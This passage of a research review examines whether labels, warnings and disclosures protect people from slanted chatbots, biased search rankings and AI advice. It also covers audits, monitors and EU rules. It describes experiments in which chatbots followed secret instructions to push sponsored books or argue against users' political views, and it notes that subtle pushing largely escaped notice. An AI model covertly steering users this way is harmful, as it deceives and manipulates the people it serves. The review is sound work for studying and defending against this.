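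Sellers face a trade-off, because some of the things that make a chatbot persuasive also make its bias easier to notice. But this protects shoppers only if sellers fear being noticed. More than three-quarters of people noticed nothing even when the chatbot pushed hard, so many sellers might see little reason to hold back.

Disclosure also reduced sales less than subtlety did. The labelled chatbot sold sponsored titles to 55.5 per cent of people and the subtle one to 40.7 per cent. Both were part of the February study, so this comparison was randomised. A rule that requires labels but allows any sales pitch could leave shoppers more exposed to influence than a secret campaign that has to stay subtle.

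### Alerts on biased search results worked better

The order of search results can also steer people without their noticing. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues tested warnings against this in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017). They asked 3,600 people, mostly Americans, to research David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the two main candidates for British prime minister in 2015. Everyone used a mock search engine with the same 30 real web pages, but for two-thirds of the participants, the pages that favoured one candidate came first.

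Without an alert, the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate rose by 39.0 per cent. For every 100 people who supported that candidate before searching, 139 did afterwards. The table shows the results with alerts.

| Alert | Increase in votes for the favoured candidate | Share of the increase removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | – |
| Banner naming the favoured candidate | 22.1% | 43% |
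| Banner, plus a mark on each result showing whom it favoured | 13.8% | 65% |

These alerts worked much better than the book labels, and the difference is probably not due to chance. One likely reason is that they marked every result, including those that favoured the other candidate. People could see that the list changed sides at the sixteenth result, and they spent more time on the pages just after that point, which were written by supporters of the other candidate. In the bookshop, the same biased chatbot described all the books, so shoppers had no independent case for the alternatives.

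The alerts also stated that the ranking was biased and named the candidate it favoured. A "Sponsored" label shows only that someone has paid, which customers may be used to. Epstein and colleagues describe an earlier study of vaccine searches in which general warnings about misleading information had little or no effect unless they came with clear facts.

Noticing the bias was not enough to protect people. Among people who saw no alert, 8.1 per cent complained of bias when the researchers asked whether anything about the results had bothered them. Votes for the favoured candidate rose by 67.9 per cent in this group, compared with 36.8 per cent among the rest. These people may have differed from the rest in many ways, but someone who trusts a search engine to put the best pages first may also take a one-sided list as evidence that one candidate is better.

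Adding the marks to the banner reduced the shift in votes by a further 8.3 percentage points. Awareness of the bias hardly changed, at 21.5 per cent with the banner alone and 23.4 per cent with both, so the marks seem to have helped by changing what people read. Only alternating the results between the two candidates removed the effect completely.

Such alerts would be harder to provide outside an experiment. Epstein and colleagues knew the direction of the bias because they had created it, and independent raters had already scored every page. Someone would have to score a real search engine's results in a similar way. Chatbot answers would be even harder to score, because a chatbot can write a different one for each user. Most participants were also judging politicians from another country after a single search, so they probably had weaker views to defend than people voting in their own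 elections.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

People in the book and search experiments were guaranteed to encounter the biased material. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot can steer people only when an opportunity arises. They built an assistant that could search the web and help with everyday tasks, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups.

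For eight weeks, one group used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, in a sentence or two and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used the assistant without these instructions. At the end, the members of one of these two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

The secret instructions shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from about zero to 0.069. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in an imaginary referendum. On this measure, the secret instructions changed the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

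The effect was small partly because many people never encountered the argument. After five weeks, only about a third of the people with the secretly instructed assistant had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then gave everyone an economic news story and suggested economic questions to discuss, which raised the figure to 60 per cent by the end. Even so, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations.

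This explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimate that the shift was 0.068 standard deviations among people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side because of the secret instructions. That is twice the overall effect but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard the argument roughly 2.4 times as often as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but they didn't change their minds any more.

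The arguments were also short. A typical conversation with the secretly instructed assistant contained 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The effect of the arguments may also have faded with time. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had discussed a relevant subject in the day before the final survey, but this is weak evidence of fading because the researchers looked at this group only after seeing the results, and its members had chosen their own topics.

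### Did users notice?

On average, people with the secretly instructed assistant were slightly more suspicious of it. They scored 0.13 standard deviations higher than the control group on whether it was trying to persuade them, and 0.12 higher on whether it felt biased. Both differences only just reached significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The open conversation raised these scores far more, by 1.55 and 1.28 standard deviations.

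The hidden campaign had roughly a tenth of the open conversation's effect on both attitudes and suspicion. In the bookshop experiment, making the chatbot subtler also reduced influence and detection by similar proportions. The estimates for the hidden campaign are too imprecise to establish a general rule, but neither experiment made a chatbot's persuasion much harder to notice without also making it much less effective.

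It is less clear whether suspicion would drive users away. They were a little less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it (both by 0.11 standard deviations), but they trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. Message counts are a poor test, because the researchers paid everyone $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. A paying customer with the same suspicion might leave, or might find the assistant too useful to give up.

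### When the user raises the subject

The basic-income experiment suggests that a company would struggle to change political views on one issue by slipping occasional remarks into unrelated conversations. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on issues where people are more divided. However, the interval around the estimated 1-point change in the imaginary vote runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. Even a 1-point change could decide a close election. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive or let it raise the subject more often, although users might then become more suspicious.

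The result also depends on how rarely the subject came up. Every customer who asks a chatbot for a book gives it a chance to steer them, which is probably one reason even the subtle chatbot in the bookshop had a large effect. Shoppers also have to choose something, often between products they know little about, while someone who mentions their rent doesn't have to take a position on basic income.

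Political questions can create the same opportunity. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a pilot in which they paid the assistant's users to discuss social media with it. For about half of them, the assistant had secret instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, to mention harms only if the user did, and to steer web searches towards evidence of benefits. The others got a balanced account.

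The one-sided version moved attitudes 0.17 standard deviations further towards a favourable view of social media. That is about half the effect of the open conversation about basic income, although the topics and comparison groups differed. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and no longer detectable by the final survey, about nine weeks after the pilot ended. The instructions were secret in both experiments, but in the pilot every participant had a reason to bring up the subject.

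People rarely ask chatbots directly how to vote. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, just before the midterm elections. Requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01 per cent of conversations, and all discussion of elections or voting made up about 0.5 per cent. But almost 6 per cent touched on politics, public policy or social issues. A slanted chatbot would have more opportunities to steer users in these broader conversations, and users might not think of their questions as political.

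None of these experiments tested a warning against this kind of slant. DiGiuseppe and Robison came closest when they told people that ChatGPT leaned towards the other party. They found no sign that this warning worked better for people who distrusted AI or who said they knew more about the topic. But their chatbot argued openly against a view each person had just stated, which gave people something specific to dispute. Someone who asks whether social media is harmful and receives only reassuring studies may find nothing in the answer to object to, even if they suspect a slant.

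The consent form for the social media pilot gave participants a weak forewarning by mentioning that they might encounter persuasive information. The assistant still changed their attitudes, but because everyone saw the notice, the pilot cannot show whether it helped.

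## Why is knowing about an influence not enough to remove it?

Someone who suspects that a chatbot is slanted, but has already taken in its answer, needs to work out how far it moved their opinion and then move it back. This is hard because they can't observe what they would have thought without the chatbot.

In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke called this problem mental contamination. It occurs when people end up with a judgement they don't want because of a mental process they are unaware of or can't control. For example, a teacher may worry that a pupil's neat handwriting raised the mark she gave the pupil's essay.

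### What it takes to correct a judgement

Wilson and Brekke argue that the teacher can correct the mark only if she notices that the handwriting affected it and wants to undo the effect. She also has to know whether the handwriting raised or lowered the mark, and by how much. She then needs enough control over her response to adjust it.

A warning can alert people to an influence, and it can tell them the direction of that influence by naming the side a chatbot will take. None of the warnings described so far told people how much the influence would change their views. That would be difficult, since the same message affects different people by different amounts.

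People therefore rely on their own theory of the bias. In *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, Petty and Wegener (1993) argued that people adjust a judgement in whichever direction they believe will cancel the bias, and by as much as they believe it affected them. They objected to the common assumption that correcting a judgement always means moving it away from whatever influenced it. If people are wrong about the direction or size of the bias, their correction will be wrong too.

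Suppose a chatbot raises someone's support for rent control by 8 points on a 100-point scale. If the person guesses that the increase was 3 points and subtracts that from their rating, 5 points of influence remain. The table shows the results for other guesses.

| What the person believes | Adjustment | Influence left |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot raised my support by 3 points | −3 | +5 |
| The chatbot had no effect on me | 0 | +8 |
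| The chatbot raised my support by 12 points | −12 | −4 |
| The chatbot lowered my support by 3 points | +3 | +11 |

A person who wrongly thinks the chatbot had no effect keeps all 8 points, even if they know perfectly well that chatbots influence people.

Averages can hide errors in how people correct for an influence. If a message shifts two people's opinions by 8 points each, and one subtracts 4 points while the other subtracts 12, the average influence left is zero, but each person is still 4 points away from their original opinion. A warning can therefore seem to work in an experiment that compares group averages, without restoring anyone's judgement.

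Wilson and Brekke reviewed earlier attempts to warn people about biases and found contradictory results. They wrote that awareness removed the bias in some studies and led people to "adjust insufficiently" in others (quoted in Econlib, 2010).

### Forewarned about a number

Some of the clearest evidence comes from anchoring, in which a number people have just seen pulls their estimate of something else towards it. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then guessed what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. Those who saw a high number guessed higher.

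Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, tested whether warnings could prevent anchoring. They asked 408 students how many doctors the local phone book listed, which the students knew little about. Most first received an "ID number" of around 1930 and said whether the number of doctors was higher or lower. A control group given no number estimated 219 doctors on average.

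Before they saw the ID number, some students read that "a number in people's heads can influence their answers to subsequent questions". The researchers asked them not to let this happen. They also told some groups, correctly, that large numbers raise people's estimates, and told another group the opposite. Other students got a warning only after seeing the ID number, after comparing it with the number of doctors, or after giving their estimate, which they could then change.

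Every group that saw an ID number gave significantly higher estimates than the control group, and no warned group differed significantly from the unwarned one. But the warnings probably had some effect. Students who learned the correct direction before making the comparison gave estimates averaging between 487 and 539. Those who received their warning last had averaged 745 before reading it, then lowered their answers significantly, though not by enough. If 745 is typical of unwarned students, the early warnings removed roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the anchor's effect. This calculation is rough because the 745 is an average from 45 people, which a few very high answers could raise a great deal.

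The group that learned the wrong direction gave an average estimate of 641, significantly higher than the groups that learned the right one. This fits Petty and Wegener's argument, because students seem to have corrected according to the theory the researchers gave them. The students may instead have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but Wilson and colleagues consider this less likely because the answers were anonymous.

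In another of the experiments, the researchers offered dinner for two to whoever gave the most accurate answer, but this incentive did not detectably reduce the anchor's effect. The experiment had only 58 students, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Knowledge helped more than the incentive did. When students were asked how many countries belonged to the United Nations, an arbitrary number had no effect on those who knew more about the subject. They could probably recall a reasonable answer, so they had nothing to correct.

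People may be swayed by a number even when they know that someone chose it to mislead them. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, reports a test of this with 112 students. They answered questions such as the size of the American population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. Others read that this person might have wanted to sway them in either direction, or that the number was random. The students' answers shifted toward the suggestions, and none of the notices made a significant difference. There were only about 14 students for each combination of notice and suggestion, so the test could have missed a moderate benefit.

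Warnings that a chatbot intended to persuade worked better when the chatbot argued openly, probably because people could start counterarguing while it was making its case. When the influence is a number, people have no argument to reject, so they have to try to correct for its influence afterwards.

People should remove all of an anchor's effect because the number is irrelevant, but some of the effect of persuasion may be justified. If a chatbot moves someone 8 points with facts that are partly sound, perhaps 5 of those points are justified, and the right correction is to take off only 3. People who are warned that the chatbot intends to persuade them still don't know how much of the change to keep.

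### Why people think the warning is for someone else

In an earlier experiment in the same series, 79 per cent of the students who had seen an ID number said it had no effect on their answer. They still estimated 322 doctors on average, compared with 221 among students who had seen no number. In most of the experiments, students thought the number had influenced other people more than themselves.

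Warnings did not correct this impression. In the forewarning experiment, the type of warning changed how strongly students thought the number affected other people's answers, but not their own. Most had accepted that the number affects people's answers without applying this to themselves.

This is probably because people judge themselves and others on different evidence. They judge others by what they know about people in general, and a warning can add to that knowledge. They judge themselves by looking back at their own thinking, where they find reasons for their answer but no trace of the ID number. Low detection rates among users of biased chatbots and writing tools may have the same cause. Cain cites a similar finding that many patients accept that conflicts of interest affect doctors in general, but few can imagine their own doctor being affected.

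Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues tried to overcome this in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002). They taught students to distinguish advertisements that featured a real expert from those that presented someone without relevant expertise as an authority. In the last of three studies, they simply told some students that they were vulnerable to the deceptive advertisements. They had other students first rate how convincing they found one of these advertisements, then pointed to the students' own ratings as evidence that it had fooled them.

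Students resisted deceptive advertisements most when the training included this demonstration. An earlier study in the series had found that the training made advertisements with real experts more persuasive, so it did not just make students doubt everything. Unlike a general warning, the demonstration gave students evidence that they themselves had been wrong. But it was part of a lesson on recognising a particular trick, so the study doesn't show that showing people they are vulnerable would be enough without the lesson.

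### When an adviser discloses a conflict of interest

Many professions require advisers to tell clients about conflicts of interest, such as a payment for recommending a product. Like an intent warning, this disclosure gives people a reason to discount what they hear. But the adviser also knows about the disclosure and can respond to it.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, studied both sides of this exchange. Students estimated the value of the coins in six jars, with advice from other students who had examined the jars closely. The estimators saw each jar for only about ten seconds and earned more for accurate answers. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. In one of the groups with this conflict of interest, a note in large bold type below the advice disclosed the conflict. Cain's dissertation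 of the same title gives the results for the 147 participants.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Recipient's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between advice and estimate | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of recipient's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

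Disclosing their incentive in the note led advisers to raise their suggestions by a further $4, although their private estimates for the jars averaged about $17 with or without the disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to compensate when they expect recipients to discount their advice, and may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

Recipients stayed about $2.50 further from the advice when they knew about the conflict. This difference was not statistically significant, and it was too small to offset the extra exaggeration.

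The average estimate under disclosure was almost exactly the $18.16 that the average jar held. But individual estimates were about $1.55 further from the truth than without disclosure. Some were much too high and others much too low, so the errors cancelled out in the average. Sah (2012) also notes that people may discount advice too little or too heavily, and that the amount varies greatly between people.

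The jars were a difficult test for recipients because most people tend to underestimate how much money a jar holds. Exaggerated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth, and sensible discounting could make them less accurate. Cain therefore describes a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each recipient kept the same adviser throughout, received detailed information about every house and, in some groups, read a disclosure in the adviser's own handwriting. This time, recipients did discount the advice significantly after disclosure. But advisers with a conflict of interest suggested about $255,000 on average when they had to disclose it, and $236,000 when they did not. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000.

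### Does disclosure really backfire?

The finding about advisers has held up better than the finding about recipients. A follow-up paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), again found that disclosure could make advice more biased, because advisers exaggerated and felt less guilty. Sah repeated the main experiment in 2019 and found the same change in advisers. But recipients did not clearly discount the advice more, give higher estimates or become less accurate, according to the entry of the same name in FORRT's catalogue of replications. Disclosure may therefore fail to help recipients without necessarily making them worse off.

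The effect of disclosure also depends on the adviser's circumstances. Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* found that compulsory disclosure made advice about coin jars more self-serving, even in a market where advisers had reputations to protect. However, *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments in which disclosure helped when advisers could avoid the conflict of interest, as they may prefer turning down a commission to admitting they took one.

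People can heavily discount a source when they judge it as a whole. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) estimates from a survey that a conflict of interest reduces the value people place on a research paper by 39 per cent on average. But lowering a paper's rating is easier than making a numerical estimate when the only detailed advice available is biased. According to *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), disclosing a conflict can also reduce trust in an adviser while making people feel more obliged to follow the advice, since refusing might suggest that they think the adviser is corrupt.

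Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in laboratory experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. In Wilson and Brekke's terms, recipients then know both that the advice is biased and roughly how to correct for it. But a doctor with a research grant from a drug company may sincerely believe in the company's drug, and the patient can't tell how much, if at all, the grant has changed the recommendation.

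In experiments with chatbots, researchers usually keep the chatbot's instructions the same whether or not users see a warning, so the results reveal little about how the persuader might respond to one. A chatbot could become more persuasive without any relief from guilt, because the company that runs it could notice that a disclosure has reduced sales and change the instructions to compensate.

### A warning about AI errors that sometimes worked

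Warnings have worked better in a medical task where people could see the evidence for themselves. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI recommended a diagnosis for each of 60 pictures. It was wrong about all ten pictures with one particular 60-to-40 mixture of colours and right about the other 50. Participants then diagnosed 25 pictures without the AI, to test whether they had picked up its bias.

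In the first experiment, with 175 students, the researchers told one group that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80 per cent were correct, and gave a third no figure. The second and third experiments used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often people misdiagnosed the kind of picture that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

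| Experiment | Information about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 per cent of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80 per cent of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

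The best evidence for the warning comes from the second experiment, with 198 people, where it reduced errors by about 13 percentage points while people were using the AI and by 14 points afterwards. In the first experiment, people told about the 20 per cent error rate did significantly better than those given no figure, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. Both experiments suggest that even a simple reminder can make people less willing to accept an AI's mistakes.

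The third experiment, with 243 participants, is less encouraging. The same general warning made hardly any difference while participants had access to the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that it still reduced the bias people carried into the unaided phase, because warned participants then did about as well as a control group that had never used the AI, while unwarned participants did significantly worse. But the direct comparison between warned and unwarned participants was not significant. This can happen even when only one of the two groups differs significantly from the control group.

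The second and third experiments used the same warning, so it is reasonable to combine their results. Together, they suggest that the warning reduced errors during AI use by about 9 percentage points, with a rough 95 per cent interval from 1 to 16. If people would have made errors 4 per cent of the time without the AI, that is nearly a third of the errors the AI caused. The warning probably helped, but by less than the second experiment alone suggests.

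### Does being able to check explain the benefit?

People who never used the AI diagnosed the critical pictures correctly 96 per cent of the time, so anyone who doubted a recommendation could look at the cells and replace the AI's answer with their own. They didn't have to estimate how much the AI had influenced them. The knowledgeable students in the anchoring experiment could rely on their own answers in much the same way.

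One result offers some support for this explanation. In the unaided phase, participants also saw pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer. Those who had read about the AI's 20 per cent error rate diagnosed these pictures in line with its earlier bias 45 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those given no figure. In the second experiment, the shares were 59 per cent with the general warning and 66 per cent without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the warnings did not clearly help when there was nothing to check, though they may have had a small benefit. Too few people took part to establish that warnings work better on pictures that can be checked.

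Being able to check can't be the whole explanation. The pictures in the third experiment were just as easy, yet people who had seen the warning still accepted nearly a third of the AI's wrong answers. More than 80 per cent of AI users said afterwards that they had noticed mistakes, and on average they put its error rate at about 20 per cent, close to the true 17 per cent. Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong did not ensure that they looked carefully at each picture.

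A better test would give people the same warning with easy and difficult pictures, and record whether they made their own diagnosis before accepting the AI's. If protection depends on checking, the warning should help mainly with the easy pictures, and mainly among people who examine them.

Opinions are harder to check than these diagnoses. A user can look up whether a chatbot's figures on rents are correct, but not how strongly they would have supported rent control if they had never talked to it.

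## What could protect users where warnings do not?

People can be warned of an influence only if someone knows about it and is willing to tell them. The researchers in most of these experiments knew which side a chatbot or writing tool favoured because they had written its instructions. A shop that tells its chatbot to push sponsored books also knows, but has a reason not to tell customers. If a model picked up a slant in training, even the company that runs it may not know.

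Some other protections don't depend on the operator being honest. People can change how they use a tool, for example by forming their own view before they consult it, and outsiders can examine the tool. But researchers have tested few of these measures to see whether they protect against attitude shifts.

### Practising without the AI

People who have done a task on their own might be quicker to notice bad advice. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with the diagnosis task they later used to study warnings. In their third experiment, 197 people diagnosed 40 pictures with an AI's advice and 40 without it, in either order. Each set of 40 included ten pictures of the kind the AI always got wrong.

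People who started without the AI misdiagnosed 7 per cent of those pictures. Once the AI began advising them, their error rate rose to 37 per cent, the same as among people who had the AI from the start. Practising without the AI first therefore gave no visible protection, although the margin of error was about 11 percentage points, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

The order still affected the unaided work. People who started with the AI misdiagnosed 33 per cent of the critical pictures after the researchers switched it off. Anyone who needs an independent judgement should therefore get it before the AI gives advice.

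### Deciding first

Vicente and Matute's participants had practised the skill, but they saw the advice before they had judged each picture. In the first experiment of *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people from Spain read witness statements about three crimes and rated the probability of each defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. They saw an AI's assessment either before or after giving their own. In the last case, the AI contradicted the witnesses.

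Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66.2 per cent were right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who saw the assessment first. But after the first group saw the assessment and could confirm or change their answers, only 43.2 per cent were right. At the same stage, 34.2 per cent of those who had seen the assessment first were right, a difference that could be due to chance. Few people in either group accepted the AI's answer outright. About 45 per cent settled on "medium", apparently as a compromise.

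A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, also found no significant benefit from judging first. Of those who had judged first, 31.3 per cent got all three misleading cases right after seeing the AI's assessment, compared with 29.5 per cent of the others. But Agudo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who judged first made better decisions, so the question remains open.

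Participants in the chatbot experiments, including Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, usually rated a policy before the conversation, and their attitudes still shifted. This is indirect evidence that stating an opinion first does not fully protect people. Writing out their reasons might protect them better, since giving a rating takes only seconds. But in Röttger and colleagues' study, people first wrote a paragraph of their own, and most still preferred the AI's version. A direct test would have some people write down their reasons before using a biased tool and compare their attitude shifts with those of people who did not.

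Even if writing first doesn't prevent a shift, it leaves a record, so people can compare their present view with what they wrote an hour earlier. They can then see roughly how far their view has moved, but not whether the arguments justified the change.

### Notices at the moment of steering

People may no longer be thinking about an advance warning by the time a chatbot tries to influence them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested notices that appeared during the conversation, as well as the briefings described earlier. A second AI checked each of the chatbot's replies. When it flagged possible manipulation, a cartoon dog barked, named the suspected tactic and asked the user a question about the exchange.

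People who could dismiss these notices followed 53.7 per cent of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7 per cent for people who had no help. People who had to type an answer before continuing followed 63.0 per cent, which did not differ significantly from either of the other rates.

The dismissible notice was the only one of four treatments with a significant effect, but its timing may not be the reason. The two versions with notices during the conversation averaged 58 per cent, and the two with advance briefings averaged 60 per cent. The groups were so small that the best result may be partly due to chance.

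People who could dismiss the notices saw an average of about 13 in 28 replies, and about four of these were for replies that the researchers had not scripted as manipulative. Most of the four were probably false alarms, because human reviewers found manipulation in only 2 per cent of such replies. With notices this frequent, people might stop reading them over weeks of use.

Still, a monitor of this kind doesn't need the chatbot's operator to admit anything. Neither do the AI "wardens" described earlier, which reduced a manipulative chatbot's success more than an honest one's.

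Other ways of requiring extra thought may work better. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several ways of making people examine an AI's plan for a piece of writing. One, called Assumptions, reduced overreliance without adding mental effort. But participants described another, WhatIF, as more helpful for giving the AI feedback. A company that chose a safeguard based on what users liked might therefore choose the wrong one.

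Information about the tool can also change what people write. Gao and colleagues showed some people charts of an AI's supposed values at the outset. Personal details appeared in 60 per cent of these people's responses, compared with 39 per cent among people who saw no charts. Their essays were also less alike. Neither benefit appeared among people who answered questions about their own values before seeing the charts.

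### Showing more than one side

If biased suggestions work by crowding out other ideas, a writing tool could help by interrupting less or offering more varied suggestions. Bhat and colleagues suggest completing sentences only when the writer's direction is already clear. They would put suggestions that might change the topic or stance in a sidebar, and show writers several options instead of one. Nobody appears to have tested whether these changes reduce attitude shifts. Showing several options would also do little good if they all favoured the same side.

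Hearing from two advisers who disagree would make it easier for users to notice one-sided advice. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compared this arrangement with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. With human advisers, judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing one side. With AI advisers, debate did not help: judges were right 78 per cent of the time after a debate and 80 per cent after hearing one side.

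One reason is that the AIs of 2023 argued badly for wrong answers. Judges were more accurate when the single AI adviser was dishonest than when it was honest. Today's models are much more persuasive, so the result with human advisers may now be the better guide. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used GPT-4o, let people question either debater, and concluded that debate helped them judge whether claims were true.

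Those experiments used questions with a right answer. For political preferences, the best evidence comes from the biased search engine experiment described earlier, in which alternating the results between the two candidates eliminated the shift in votes. Most of the other measures in the table have not been tested in a comparable way.

| Change to the tool or the order of work | What researchers measured | Tested against attitude shift? |
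|---|---|---|
| Practising without the AI first | Wrong diagnoses | No |
| Judging each case before seeing the AI's advice | Verdicts | No |
| Notices during the conversation | Suggestions followed | No |
| Charts of the AI's values | Text taken from the AI | No |
| Two advisers on opposite sides | Correct answers | No |
| Fewer, separate or more varied writing suggestions | Nothing yet | No |
| Search results that alternate between candidates | Voting preferences | Yes |

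### Can outsiders measure a slant?

After their 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues called for closer monitoring of the opinions built into AI language tools. An outside auditor could do this without relying on users to notice anything.

Trained reviewers can be fairly reliable. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study, two reviewers checked 150 of the chatbot replies and agreed 91 per cent of the time on whether a reply was manipulative. By contrast, 80 per cent of participants never flagged a manipulative reply. The reviewers had more trouble with flattery and with topics that the chatbot introduced without being asked.

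Auditors could also compare a writing tool's suggestions with what people write unaided. In Bhat and colleagues' logs, when a topic's share of the suggestions was one percentage point higher, its share of the finished posts was about 0.64 points higher. But those assistants were told to take sides, and an ordinary tool's slant would probably be weaker.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tests ordinary models by having a second AI play a user who is sometimes neutral and sometimes pushes for one side. An auditor can therefore separate a model's own leaning from its tendency to agree with the user.

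The result can depend on which simulated user tries to persuade the model. When the model had no view of its own, the strongest of three simulated users persuaded it only 6.3 percentage points more often than the weakest. The choice of user mattered more when the model already had an opinion. Auditors comparing models would therefore need to use the same simulated user each time.

An audit also has to examine what real users receive, because an operator can change a chatbot's instructions the day after a test or give it different instructions for different customers.

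### What would count as neutral?

Measuring a difference between two sides is easier than deciding how large it should be. For example, the chatbot in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment was correcting economic misconceptions, and a rule giving both sides equal space would have required it to argue for them as well.

Public opinion is no better as a standard, since it varies between countries and is sometimes wrong about facts. Expert opinion helps with factual questions, but it cannot settle how much weight to give liberty or equality. A tool can also influence people without taking a side. Bhat and colleagues point out that any assistant has to choose which examples and arguments to present.

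Asking a model for its opinions may not reveal how it will behave, either. To make their charts, Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4o 15 questions from an international survey of values, repeating each at least ten times. Most of the writing suggestions GPT-4o then produced were neutral towards those values. An auditor who relied on the questionnaire could have reported a slant that hardly appeared in the suggestions.

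Regulators could avoid some of these disputes by asking narrower questions, such as whether an operator told a chatbot to favour one side or accepted money to promote a product. These questions have factual answers even when people disagree about what is neutral.

### Published instructions and separate advertising

The best evidence for publishing a chatbot's instructions comes from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent warning, which quoted them. The two researchers argue that such disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit, because an operator could publish misleading instructions. Published instructions would not reveal a slant that came from training, so auditors would still have to test what the chatbot writes.

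Developers may be able to remove advertising's influence instead of disclosing it. In the e-book experiment, more than twice as many people chose a sponsored title when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them as when it just listed those titles first. If the model that writes the recommendations is not told which books are sponsored, it cannot describe them more warmly for that reason or make the others sound dull. Sponsors could still buy a prominent place beside the answer. The experiment did not test this arrangement directly, but its results suggest that most of the influence came from the text, not the order of the books.

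### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the article became applicable on 2 August 2026. An identity label of this kind made almost no difference to persuasion in their experiment. The duty does not require anyone to reveal the chatbot's goal. It also falls on the provider that develops the system or puts its name on it, although the campaign using the system may decide what it argues for.

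Other parts of Article 50 require machine-readable marks on AI-generated content and, in some cases, a visible notice on published text about matters of public interest. These marks and notices help readers and platforms trace where a text came from, but a person using autocomplete cannot learn from them which side the suggestions favour.

Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

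This ban is in principle better suited to covert influence than a disclosure rule, because it does not depend on users noticing or resisting the influence. But its conditions are strict. Although the persuasive bookseller changed many people's choices, an unwanted e-book is unlikely to count as significant harm. A small shift in political attitudes might not count as a decision. Proof would also be difficult, because a randomised experiment can show that a chatbot changed many decisions without identifying which people it affected.

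Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising comes closer to the disclosures that worked. Since 10 October 2025, it has required political advertisements to carry a label that names the sponsor, among other details. Advertisers who use personal data to target people must also explain the main criteria they used. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say that the regulation does not govern AI chatbots but offers a better model than identity labels. But its definition of political advertising includes messages spread "by any means", so it might apply to a party's own campaign chatbot.

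However, naming a sponsor may not be enough. Everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment read that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, but only a statement of the chatbot's aim and methods made it less persuasive. A familiar sponsor might arouse more suspicion than an unnamed campaign, but the experiment did not test this.

### Why label AI at all?

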